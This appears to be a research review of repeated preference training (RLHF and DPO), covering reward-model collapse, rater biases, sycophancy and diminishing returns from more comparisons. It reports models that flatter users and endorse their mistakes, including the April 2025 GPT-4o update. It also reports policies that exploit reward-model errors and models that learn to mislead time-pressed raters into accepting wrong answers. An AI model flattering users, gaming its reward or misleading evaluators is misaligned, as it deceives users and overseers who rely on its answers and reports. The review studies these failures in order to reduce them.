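The clearest collapse in Gauthier and colleagues' work occurs in a simulation without language. Each answer is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the true reward has a single peak. The reward model is a network with two layers of 32 units, or about 1,400 weights. Each of the 4,000 rounds adds five new points, and the reward model trains on the latest 50. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away, but with the correction that had access to the true reward, the policy reached the peak.

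Either of two changes largely prevented the collapse without any correction. One was using layers of 256 units, for about 69,000 weights in total. The other was keeping all past data, which brought the policy close to the peak with the original small network. Keeping only the latest 500 points did not reliably prevent the collapse, perhaps because they cover just the last 100 rounds.

An invented example shows why size and memory matter. Suppose the best summary of a post has 40 words and the policy starts at about 20. Raters prefer the longer summaries in the first batch, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy moves to 70 words. In the second batch, raters prefer the shorter summaries. A reward model trained only on the second batch may send the policy back to 20 words. Keeping both batches doesn't help much if the reward model can represent only "longer is better"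 or "shorter is better", because the batches favor opposite directions. A reward model that is trained on both batches and can represent a preference that peaks at some length can place the best length between 20 and 70 words, and the next round of comparisons can narrow that range.

Wolf and colleagues' best runs met both conditions reasonably well, and their worst runs were much closer to the simulation that collapsed.

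| Runs | Feedback kept | Policy starts each round from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, best | All | Supervised model | Over-optimisation shrinks |
| Wolf and colleagues, worst | Constant-size sample | Last policy | Gold score stays at or below zero after round 2 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Latest 50 points | Last policy | Policy drifts away from the peak |
| Gauthier and colleagues, larger network | Latest 50 points | Last policy | Collapse mostly disappears |
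| Gauthier and colleagues, full history | All | Last policy | Policy comes close to the peak |

On this reading, the studies mostly agree that repeated feedback works if the reward model can represent what the raters want and keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. Restarting the policy also helps prevent collapse. Even Wolf and colleagues' runs that used only the newest comparisons avoided it when they restarted. For a narrow task, it therefore makes sense to pool comparisons across rounds, restart from the supervised model and use a larger reward model than seems necessary.

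None of this guarantees that the process converges. Wolf and colleagues relate this process to performative prediction, the theory of models whose predictions change the data they are later trained on. A reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining the reward model on that policy's answers produces the same reward model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth, the loss curves upwards in every direction, and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers.

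PPO generally breaks the last condition. At β = 0.0001, raising one answer's score by 0.001 relative to another's multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by e^10, or about 22,000. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature condition at 81 points in their small simulation, and it failed at all of them. Stability would not be enough anyway, because a reward model could correctly score everything the policy writes, and so never change, without having seen the better answers that the policy doesn't write.

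### Repeated DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, but repeating it creates a similar loop, because each round's policy usually becomes the next round's reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that this passes errors on. If noisy comparisons pull the policy away from what people prefer, the next round uses that distorted policy as its reference, and the errors can grow. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study the loop for IPO, one of the relatives of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues tested. They prove that the policy is stable under some settings, but under others it swings back and forth indefinitely or loses its variety. Their analysis extends to DPO, so whether repeated rounds help depends partly on how strongly each round trains the policy and where its answers come from.

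*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) provides an example from one narrow task, reconstructing a text from the internal activations it produced in a language model. The researchers ran up to six rounds of DPO on better and worse reconstructions. The first few rounds improved the model a lot, and later rounds improved it less. The model kept giving different outputs for different inputs, but it repeated itself more within each output as the rounds went on. The researchers therefore chose the version that did best on validation data instead of automatically using the last one.

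Generating new answers in each round is a poor substitute for collecting new feedback. *SIPO* (2025) trained image and video generators for ten rounds, each with 3,000 new prompts, and used the same reward model to rank the outputs in every round. Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for such generators, got worse over the rounds. A variant that limits each update held steady or improved slightly, and after the last round it won over 15% more comparisons than Diffusion-DPO.

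*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) removed the judge. It first trained a 4-billion-parameter model towards a trait with 100 examples, then used the model's own outputs as the preferred answers in further cycles of DPO. When each cycle continued from the last model, two of the traits tested tended to grow, sometimes to an extreme, and sentences became much shorter. No rater had asked for either change, and nothing in the loop could correct them.

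Repeated training looks safer when each round ends with a measured outcome. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model in six simulated environments where conversations could end in a deal. The trained model outperformed the starting policy on held-out cases in all six, and the reward never collapsed. In some environments the model soon reached agreement nearly as often as it could, and later rounds brought no gain or a slight decline. However, the reward came from the deal itself, not from a learned model of quality that the policy could exploit.

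### Larger models and human raters

The policies in the two main studies had 410 million and about a billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues justify using a small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not change the shape of the over-optimisation curve, but that finding comes from a single round. A more capable policy might find a new reward model's errors faster than four rounds of comparisons can correct them. It might also write more varied answers, which would give raters a wider range to compare. Results from four rounds on a broad set of instructions also may not hold for a tenth round on a narrow task.

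Simulated raters also leave out the noise in human labels, and some of that noise would carry over into later rounds of a continued run. Pooling labels should average out random disagreements, but it also keeps outdated judgements if the raters' instructions change halfway through.

More rounds also can't correct an error that the rater makes consistently. As the proxy reward model gets closer to the gold model, it also learns the gold model's mistakes, yet the measured gap between them still shrinks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, the gold judge mistakenly rewarded refusals. If human raters consistently favour longer or more flattering answers, each new batch of comparisons trains the reward model to match that preference more accurately.

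## What if human raters reward the wrong thing?

Raters sometimes prefer the worse answer. Even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would then train the policy to give worse answers, and more rounds of feedback from the same raters would not correct this.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, mathematically. Suppose raters prefer an answer that endorses the user's mistake to one that corrects it in 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that preference into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model endorses the mistake in 20% of its answers, the best policy endorses it in 27% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the model endorse the mistake almost every time, even when the reward model has made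 no error. If the reference model endorsed the mistake in only 0.1% of its answers, the rate would rise to only 0.15% at β = 1 and about 5% at β = 0.1.

Training can make agreement more common even if raters don't favour every agreeing answer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers then have a slightly lower average score than the correction. Training at β = 1 still makes agreement more common, because it nearly eliminates the absurd answer and makes the other nine more likely.

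### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a regression to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

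"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" describes a test based on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote two answers, one that persuasively endorsed the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest group, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. This was close to a worst case, since each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts.

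Using that reward model to choose the best of up to 32 drafts made the model less likely to repeat a user's error, but using it for reinforcement learning made the model more likely to do so. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on those questions as n grew, and less sycophantic on the others. The overall direction therefore depends on the mix of questions. (These reward models are imperfect, so part of the preference for agreement may be their own error and not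 the raters'.)

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and most earlier measurements didn't separate those cases well from ones where the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

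| Dataset | Who judged | Overall gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. On valid factual claims, for example, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But a reward model trained on many such cases could still learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

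Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this worsens sycophancy, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the problem is asking people which answer is better. The Community Alignment figures count against such a general claim, since those raters also chose the answer they thought was better and showed almost no preference for agreement.

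### Length, layout and confidence

In some datasets, raters only slightly prefer longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the chosen answers in its data as only slightly longer than the rejected ones. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning in chat. Some of the gains that developers report from preference training may therefore be due to longer answers.

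*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired or can't judge the content may assume that longer is better. If this helps explain the preference for longer answers, the bias should be worse on difficult material.

Reward models can also exaggerate raters' weak preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared reward models' choices with people's. Overall, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features, which had a correlation of −0.12 with their choices, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. Training on extra examples that marked the exaggerated version as worse reduced this to 32.5%.

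List formatting was different, because people liked it too. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data used a list, raters chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Better modelling would not remove this preference, because the raters really have it.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove this bias, score concise wrong answers above long correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two other corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. A simpler remedy on a narrow task is to require answers of about the same length, as in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries of under 48 tokens, so that the policy has little room to gain by padding.

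Confidence also affects what people accept. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted an AI partner's wrong statements 59% of the time, but only 34% when the researchers added hedges to only the wrong statements. When the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, some were added to correct statements, and acceptance of those dropped from 87% to 49%. Training for acceptance could therefore teach a model to stop hedging, whether or not it is right. The evidence is thin, since the first comparison covers only 36 hedged statements and the participants were working with the AI rather than choosing between answers.

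### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail about the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the training data and the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward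 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, and none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called that decision wrong.

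OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good.

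The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same approval that OpenAI had just added to the reward. Meta had found a similar problem in its social chat models, where thumbs-up ratings favoured flattery. However, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a training run without the new signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

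### Raters under time pressure

People can also approve a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how preference training changes how often this happens on two tasks with known correct answers. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

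The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

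Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. The raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had produced the work. The table shows how often they approved the work overall and their false acceptance rate, which is how often they accepted work on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

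| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but anyone who measured progress by the raters' approval would have seen a clear improvement on both tasks. On the reading task, the raters now accepted most of the wrong answers in this group, so another round of their feedback would probably have rewarded mistakes.

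The raters used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. Reinforcement learning itself was not the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models improved and their errors misled the raters far less often.

The study is a limited guide to ordinary RLHF. Its raters judged each answer on its own as right or wrong, while RLHF raters usually compare two answers, which might expose errors they would miss in one alone. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the raters' skill. The programming reward came from two tests, so that result shows the effect of rewarding only what raters usually check, not the effect of training on their comparisons.

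### When raters disagree

Raters in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between raters judging programs, even though each program was either right or wrong. How this disagreement affects training depends on its cause.

Suppose each rater makes random slips and picks the better summary 83% of the time. Two raters then agree about 72% of the time. Even a perfect reward model could predict only 83% of single judgements. Collecting more judgements of each comparison solves the problem, since a majority of five raters is right 96% of the time.

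The same 72% would arise if 44% of the pairs were obvious to everyone and raters chose at random on the rest. For the pairs where they chose at random, a majority of five would be no better than one rater, and the labels would give the reward model no information about quality.

It would also arise if 83% of raters always preferred short summaries and 17% always preferred long ones. Every judgement would be sincere, but a majority vote would hide the smaller group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that how a developer pools such judgements determines which interpretations the model can learn from. A team can tell the three cases apart only if several people judge the same pairs, but most of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons had only one rater.

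Some judgements may not reflect a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers on subjects they had no opinion about, and gave different answers when asked again. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of ratings, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would reverse some close votes, so the 18.6% figure alone doesn't prove that the remaining verdicts are better. But the inconsistency was biased in one direction, so collecting more judgements from the same people would not average it out.

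### Better raters, clearer criteria and automatic checks

Expert raters may catch errors that crowdworkers miss. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o when the numbers looked good. But Wen and colleagues' raters were experienced too, and false acceptance still rose. More time may matter as much as expertise. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Such group review is expensive, so a team might reserve it for a sample of each round's answers.

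Choosing raters who agree with each other is cheaper and makes the data more consistent, but the reward model may also learn the mistakes they share. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting raters was their agreement with its own researchers, so those mistakes may include ones the researchers also make.

Written criteria help when raters disagree about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues use the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. On a narrow task, a team can replace such a word with questions that have definite answers, such as whether a summary makes any claim that the post does not.

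Vague criteria can introduce a bias of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge grade answers by criteria based on values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on criteria that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on criteria that played the value down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Badly chosen wording can therefore cause harm, though the harm was modest even when the researchers looked for it.

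Developers can also give raters an AI assistant that criticises an answer, writes tests for a program or argues the opposite case. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such methods had not tried them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters here. An assistant may also introduce biases that the raters lack. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, AI judges preferred the more flattering of two answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. It seems safer for an assistant to point raters to evidence they can check, such as the sentence in the source that contradicts a summary, than to recommend a verdict.

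An automatic check can replace the rater's judgement of correctness if it covers the task, but Wen and colleagues' two simple tests did not cover it.

If the raters' bias is known, a team can also subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement with false claims that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic. The penalty needs a detector that reliably recognises such agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as it exploits a reward model's.

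### Which narrow tasks suit human judgement?

Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions for trusting ratings: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they have stable views about it, and the way they are asked doesn't distort those views. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that raters must also be able to find the important errors in the time available.

Summaries of short posts mostly meet these conditions, because the rater can read the whole post. Even so, some raters choose a fluent summary with a factual error over an accurate one. Raters' judgements are more reliable when their own reaction is close to the goal, as with the tone of a customer-service reply or the wording of an advertisement aimed at people like them.

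Human ratings are much less reliable for answers about long documents, for programs, and for legal or medical answers judged by non-specialists. They are also doubtful when users have a stake in the verdict. For example, a tool that comments on users' essays and learns from their ratings is likely to become too generous.

Many narrow tasks combine both kinds of quality. A plain-language summary of a contract has to be clear to a customer and faithful to the contract. Customers can judge clarity, but the team should have a lawyer with enough time judge faithfulness, or check the summary against a list of the contract's main terms. The team can also slip answers with known errors into each batch of comparisons. If raters accept more of the current policy's errors than they did of the previous version's, their approval is no longer a reliable measure of improvement.

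## How fast do the returns diminish?

Even when raters judge well, each new comparison tends to add less than the one before, and a team has to guess how much less before paying for another batch. Returns also diminish at different rates depending on whether the team adds comparisons for the reward model, prompts for training the policy, or sampled answers per prompt.

### The square root of a logarithm

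Aouad and colleagues studied the number of comparisons most directly. They prove that the gain in true reward over the reference model is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit.

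If K is smaller, this is Mroueh's limit on how much a policy can gain while staying close to the reference model.

M limits the improvement because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this theory, contain no information about any others. An answer outside the data is therefore, on average, no better than a typical one from the reference model. At most, training can find the best of the roughly 2pM answers in the data that suit the prompt. If scores are normally distributed, the best of N is expected to be at most σ × √(2 log N) above the mean. This bound grows as slowly as it does in best-of-n.

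K should grow with log M. Picking the best of N answers moves a policy about log N nats, so M comparisons that can identify the best of 2pM answers support a K of about log(2pM) nats. A smaller K leaves some of the data unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. With p = 1, 10,000 comparisons support about 9.9 nats and a million support about 14.5, so a hundred times more data supports only 4.6 more nats.

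A team could get fairly close to this limit. With 10,000 comparisons, raters could judge every pair among 141 answers, which would rank them completely. Aouad and colleagues prove that choosing from such a ranking comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when M is very large. Random errors by raters don't change this result, because they average out in each answer's share of wins.

If M sets the limit, the gain grows roughly as √log M:

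| Comparisons | √log M | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | – |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 10% |

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 10,000 to a million raises √log M by about 22%. An additional comparison raises it less than a hundredth as much at a million comparisons as at 10,000. Doubling the value of √log M reached with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

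### Fitting the formula to data

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A small chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, about a third of them on coding, and the gold model judged 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then picked one of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score at any n. These gains are best-case because a real team would need raters to find that n.

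For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a constant plus a multiple of √log M fitted the gains with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Using log M instead gave 0.990, √M gave 0.803 and M gave 0.571. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M (0.954 against 0.951). For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

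The data are therefore strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but only weak evidence against log M. The choice between log M and √log M affects forecasts, because log M rises by 50% between 10,000 comparisons and a million, while √log M rises by 22%. The fitted constant also affects forecasts. If the gain were √log M − 2, for example, it would rise by 66% over that range.

Counting can't fully explain the fit, because every answer in the test was new. The proxies must have learned features of good answers that carry over to other prompts, and the theory represents this only through p.

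Aouad and colleagues leave open whether the formula holds for real human preferences and for trained policies. They did not train a policy but only selected or reweighted stored answers. They also leave adaptive collection for future work. Their theorem assumes the pairs were chosen without information about which answers are good. In repeated rounds, however, earlier judgements shape the answers that raters see next.

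### Choosing comparisons during training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how much adaptive collection can save. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a broad set of prompts, using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human raters. The baseline collected every comparison on the original model's answers before training began. The adaptive method updated its own reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

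The adaptive method also chose which answers to compare. It generated 16 answers to each prompt and sent the simulated rater the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, measured by how much 100 small networks attached to the reward model disagreed. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, "positive" and "Neutral" made an informative pair, while "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." did not.

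With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the adaptive method matched the baseline's result with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million adaptive comparisons would match a billion ordinary ones, but this is an extrapolation far beyond their data. It uses the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. With any positive b, this curve approaches 100% as n grows, so it can't predict a plateau at a lower win rate. The same simulator also supplied the feedback and judged the results, so the usual doubt about gold-model studies applies.

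The tenfold saving is more credible because it comes from policies that the team trained. The saving could be larger on a narrow task, where many answers will be near-duplicates and it is useful to avoid uninformative pairs. It could also be smaller, because the reward model may need fewer comparisons to begin with. Either way, choosing comparisons better can relax the limit from M but not the one from K.

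### Early plateaus in trained policies

Returns fell off much sooner in the broadest earlier test. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models for *Does RLHF Scale?*, with policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters. They trained their reward models on human preferences in chat and on correctness labels in mathematics and code, so the results mix two kinds of reward. The table shows some of their results for a 9-billion-parameter policy.

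| Training | Reward model | Answers sampled per prompt | MATH (%) | Average of five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | – | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| PPO | 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| PPO | 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 53.6 |

Going from 4 to 16 samples added 0.7 points to the average with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. Most of the benefit came from going from one sample to four. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality used here without its reasoning questions, scores dropped markedly at 16 samples. The smaller reward model also did better than the larger one there. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference data.

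More training did not help much either. The researchers collected over 200,000 prompts and tracked performance during training. The reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and code improved quickly at first and then barely moved. These scores mostly flattened, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold scores eventually fell as the proxy score rose.

Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

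Using the reward model to pick the best of N answers raised scores much more than PPO training with N answers per prompt. The policy could therefore already produce better answers, and the reward model could often identify them. Training did not make the policy produce them reliably, so at least part of the plateau came from the optimisation method.

A later study by an overlapping team, *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. It encouraged more varied answers during training by sampling up to 64 per prompt and making unlikely words more probable, and results kept improving with more samples. Reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model of the same family from 60.2% to 65.8% on a 500-problem version of MATH, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 77.2% to 87.4%. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because their supervised training differed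 and the reward in *T1* could be a simple check of the answer. But *T1* shows that the plateau at 16 samples was not a general limit of reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues also found, with 11,000 mathematics questions, that covering more questions improved the reward model more than labelling extra solutions to the same ones. For a summariser, this suggests spending the labelling budget on comparisons for many different posts before collecting many comparisons on each. The researchers also tried labelling each step of a solution as well as the final answer. This consistently improved answer selection on MATH, the task with step labels, but had mixed effects on other tests, which matter less to a team that cares about only one task.

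### When more prompts made the results worse

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million new training prompts to a set of 1 million. The larger set brought no overall improvement. Test scores peaked at about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

The researchers used a reward model to compare the policy's answer to each new prompt with a reference answer. The policy's answer scored higher on about 90% of the prompts. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited errors in the reward model. Exploitation was more frequent and more serious at higher scores. Training on most of the new prompts was therefore reinforcing the policy's exploitation of these errors.

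When only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts were added to the original million, a model of about 25 billion parameters kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the same model trained on the original prompts alone levelled off. Adding the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% instead made the results worse, because the reward model was easier to exploit on the extra prompts.

How long training kept helping depended on the type of reward. On tasks without a known correct answer, test scores improved for about 2,100 steps and then began to fall. When the reward model could compare answers with a known solution, scores improved for about 2,800 steps. With automatic checks, such as running code, scores improved throughout the run. A narrow writing task is most like the first case, so its training will likely need to stop earliest.

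The study used these prompts for practice and did not vary the number of human comparisons, so it doesn't contradict the slow but steady growth that Aouad and colleagues found. A team could apply both results by collecting comparisons on prompts where its reward model is weak and limiting practice to prompts where the reward model's scores are reliable. Low scores alone don't prove that a prompt is useful, since some prompts are impossible or badly written.

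### Do larger reward models help?

Larger reward models learn some parts of quality much more readily than others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum network Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as preferences. With more training, models of all sizes got steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. The 72-billion-parameter model also improved on every test of questions with known answers, while the smallest improved on none. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help models of any size, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

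Style explains part of this. Early in training, one model predicted the voters' choice 82% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. The second figure then rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Larger models and models trained for longer relied less on length, which could lower their scores on tests whose judges liked long answers. After a correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still brought no clear gain.

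Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest model on three public preference datasets. Without the forum training, its agreement with human votes from Chatbot Arena was 64.8% after about 7,000 comparisons, 65.1% after 100,000 and 68.1% after 800,000. That is a gain of just over 3 points with more than a hundred times as much data. The datasets also differ in quality and subject, so the number of comparisons may not explain the whole gain. Forum training added 1.9 points to the model with 7,000 comparisons but only 0.8 to the one with 800,000. Starting with a reward model that has already learned general preferences may therefore help most when a team has few comparisons for a narrow task.

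Other results on size are mixed. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model's validation loss fell as size and computing power increased, following a power law with an R² of about 0.99. Each tenfold increase therefore shrinks the loss by the same factor, so the absolute improvement gets smaller each time. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two families of ordinary reward models, the 7- or 8-billion-parameter version beat the 20- or 27-billion-parameter one. Its own reward models, which reason before judging, gained more from training at larger sizes, although the trend comes from only three sizes.

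A team can also collect several verdicts on each answer from a reward model and combine them. *RRC* (2026) found that extra verdicts from a 3-billion-parameter reward model kept improving accuracy, but by less and less. As with human raters, extra verdicts reduce only random errors.

### Has the method slowed, or has the test run out?

A flat score may mean that the model has stopped improving or that the test can't measure further improvement. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its practical ceiling. When the best models are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which better models or methods may later overcome. They find saturation in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks.

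That share may be too high. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the margin of error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so a test with 5,000 questions counts as having about 71. They do this to keep very large tests from dominating their index, but it makes models look more alike than they are. They also use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the index alone doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

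The MATH scores in *Does RLHF Scale?* levelled off near 53%, below the 68.0% that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has scored on MATH. The ByteDance scores also stopped rising well below 100%. In both studies, the slowdown came from the training or the models rather than the tests. The school mathematics scores in *Does RLHF Scale?*, which rose from 85.3% to about 87%, are harder to interpret because they were already high.

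Win rates have a ceiling of their own. Suppose a summariser improves by exactly one point of true reward in each round, and raters always compare it with the original model. The Bradley-Terry formula gives these win rates:

| Round | True reward gained | Win rate against the original | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
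| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

The apparent gains shrink to almost nothing even though the model improves by the same amount each round. Comparing each version with the previous one would give 73% in every round. Wolf and colleagues measured gold scores directly, so the plateau they saw after about three rounds has a different cause.

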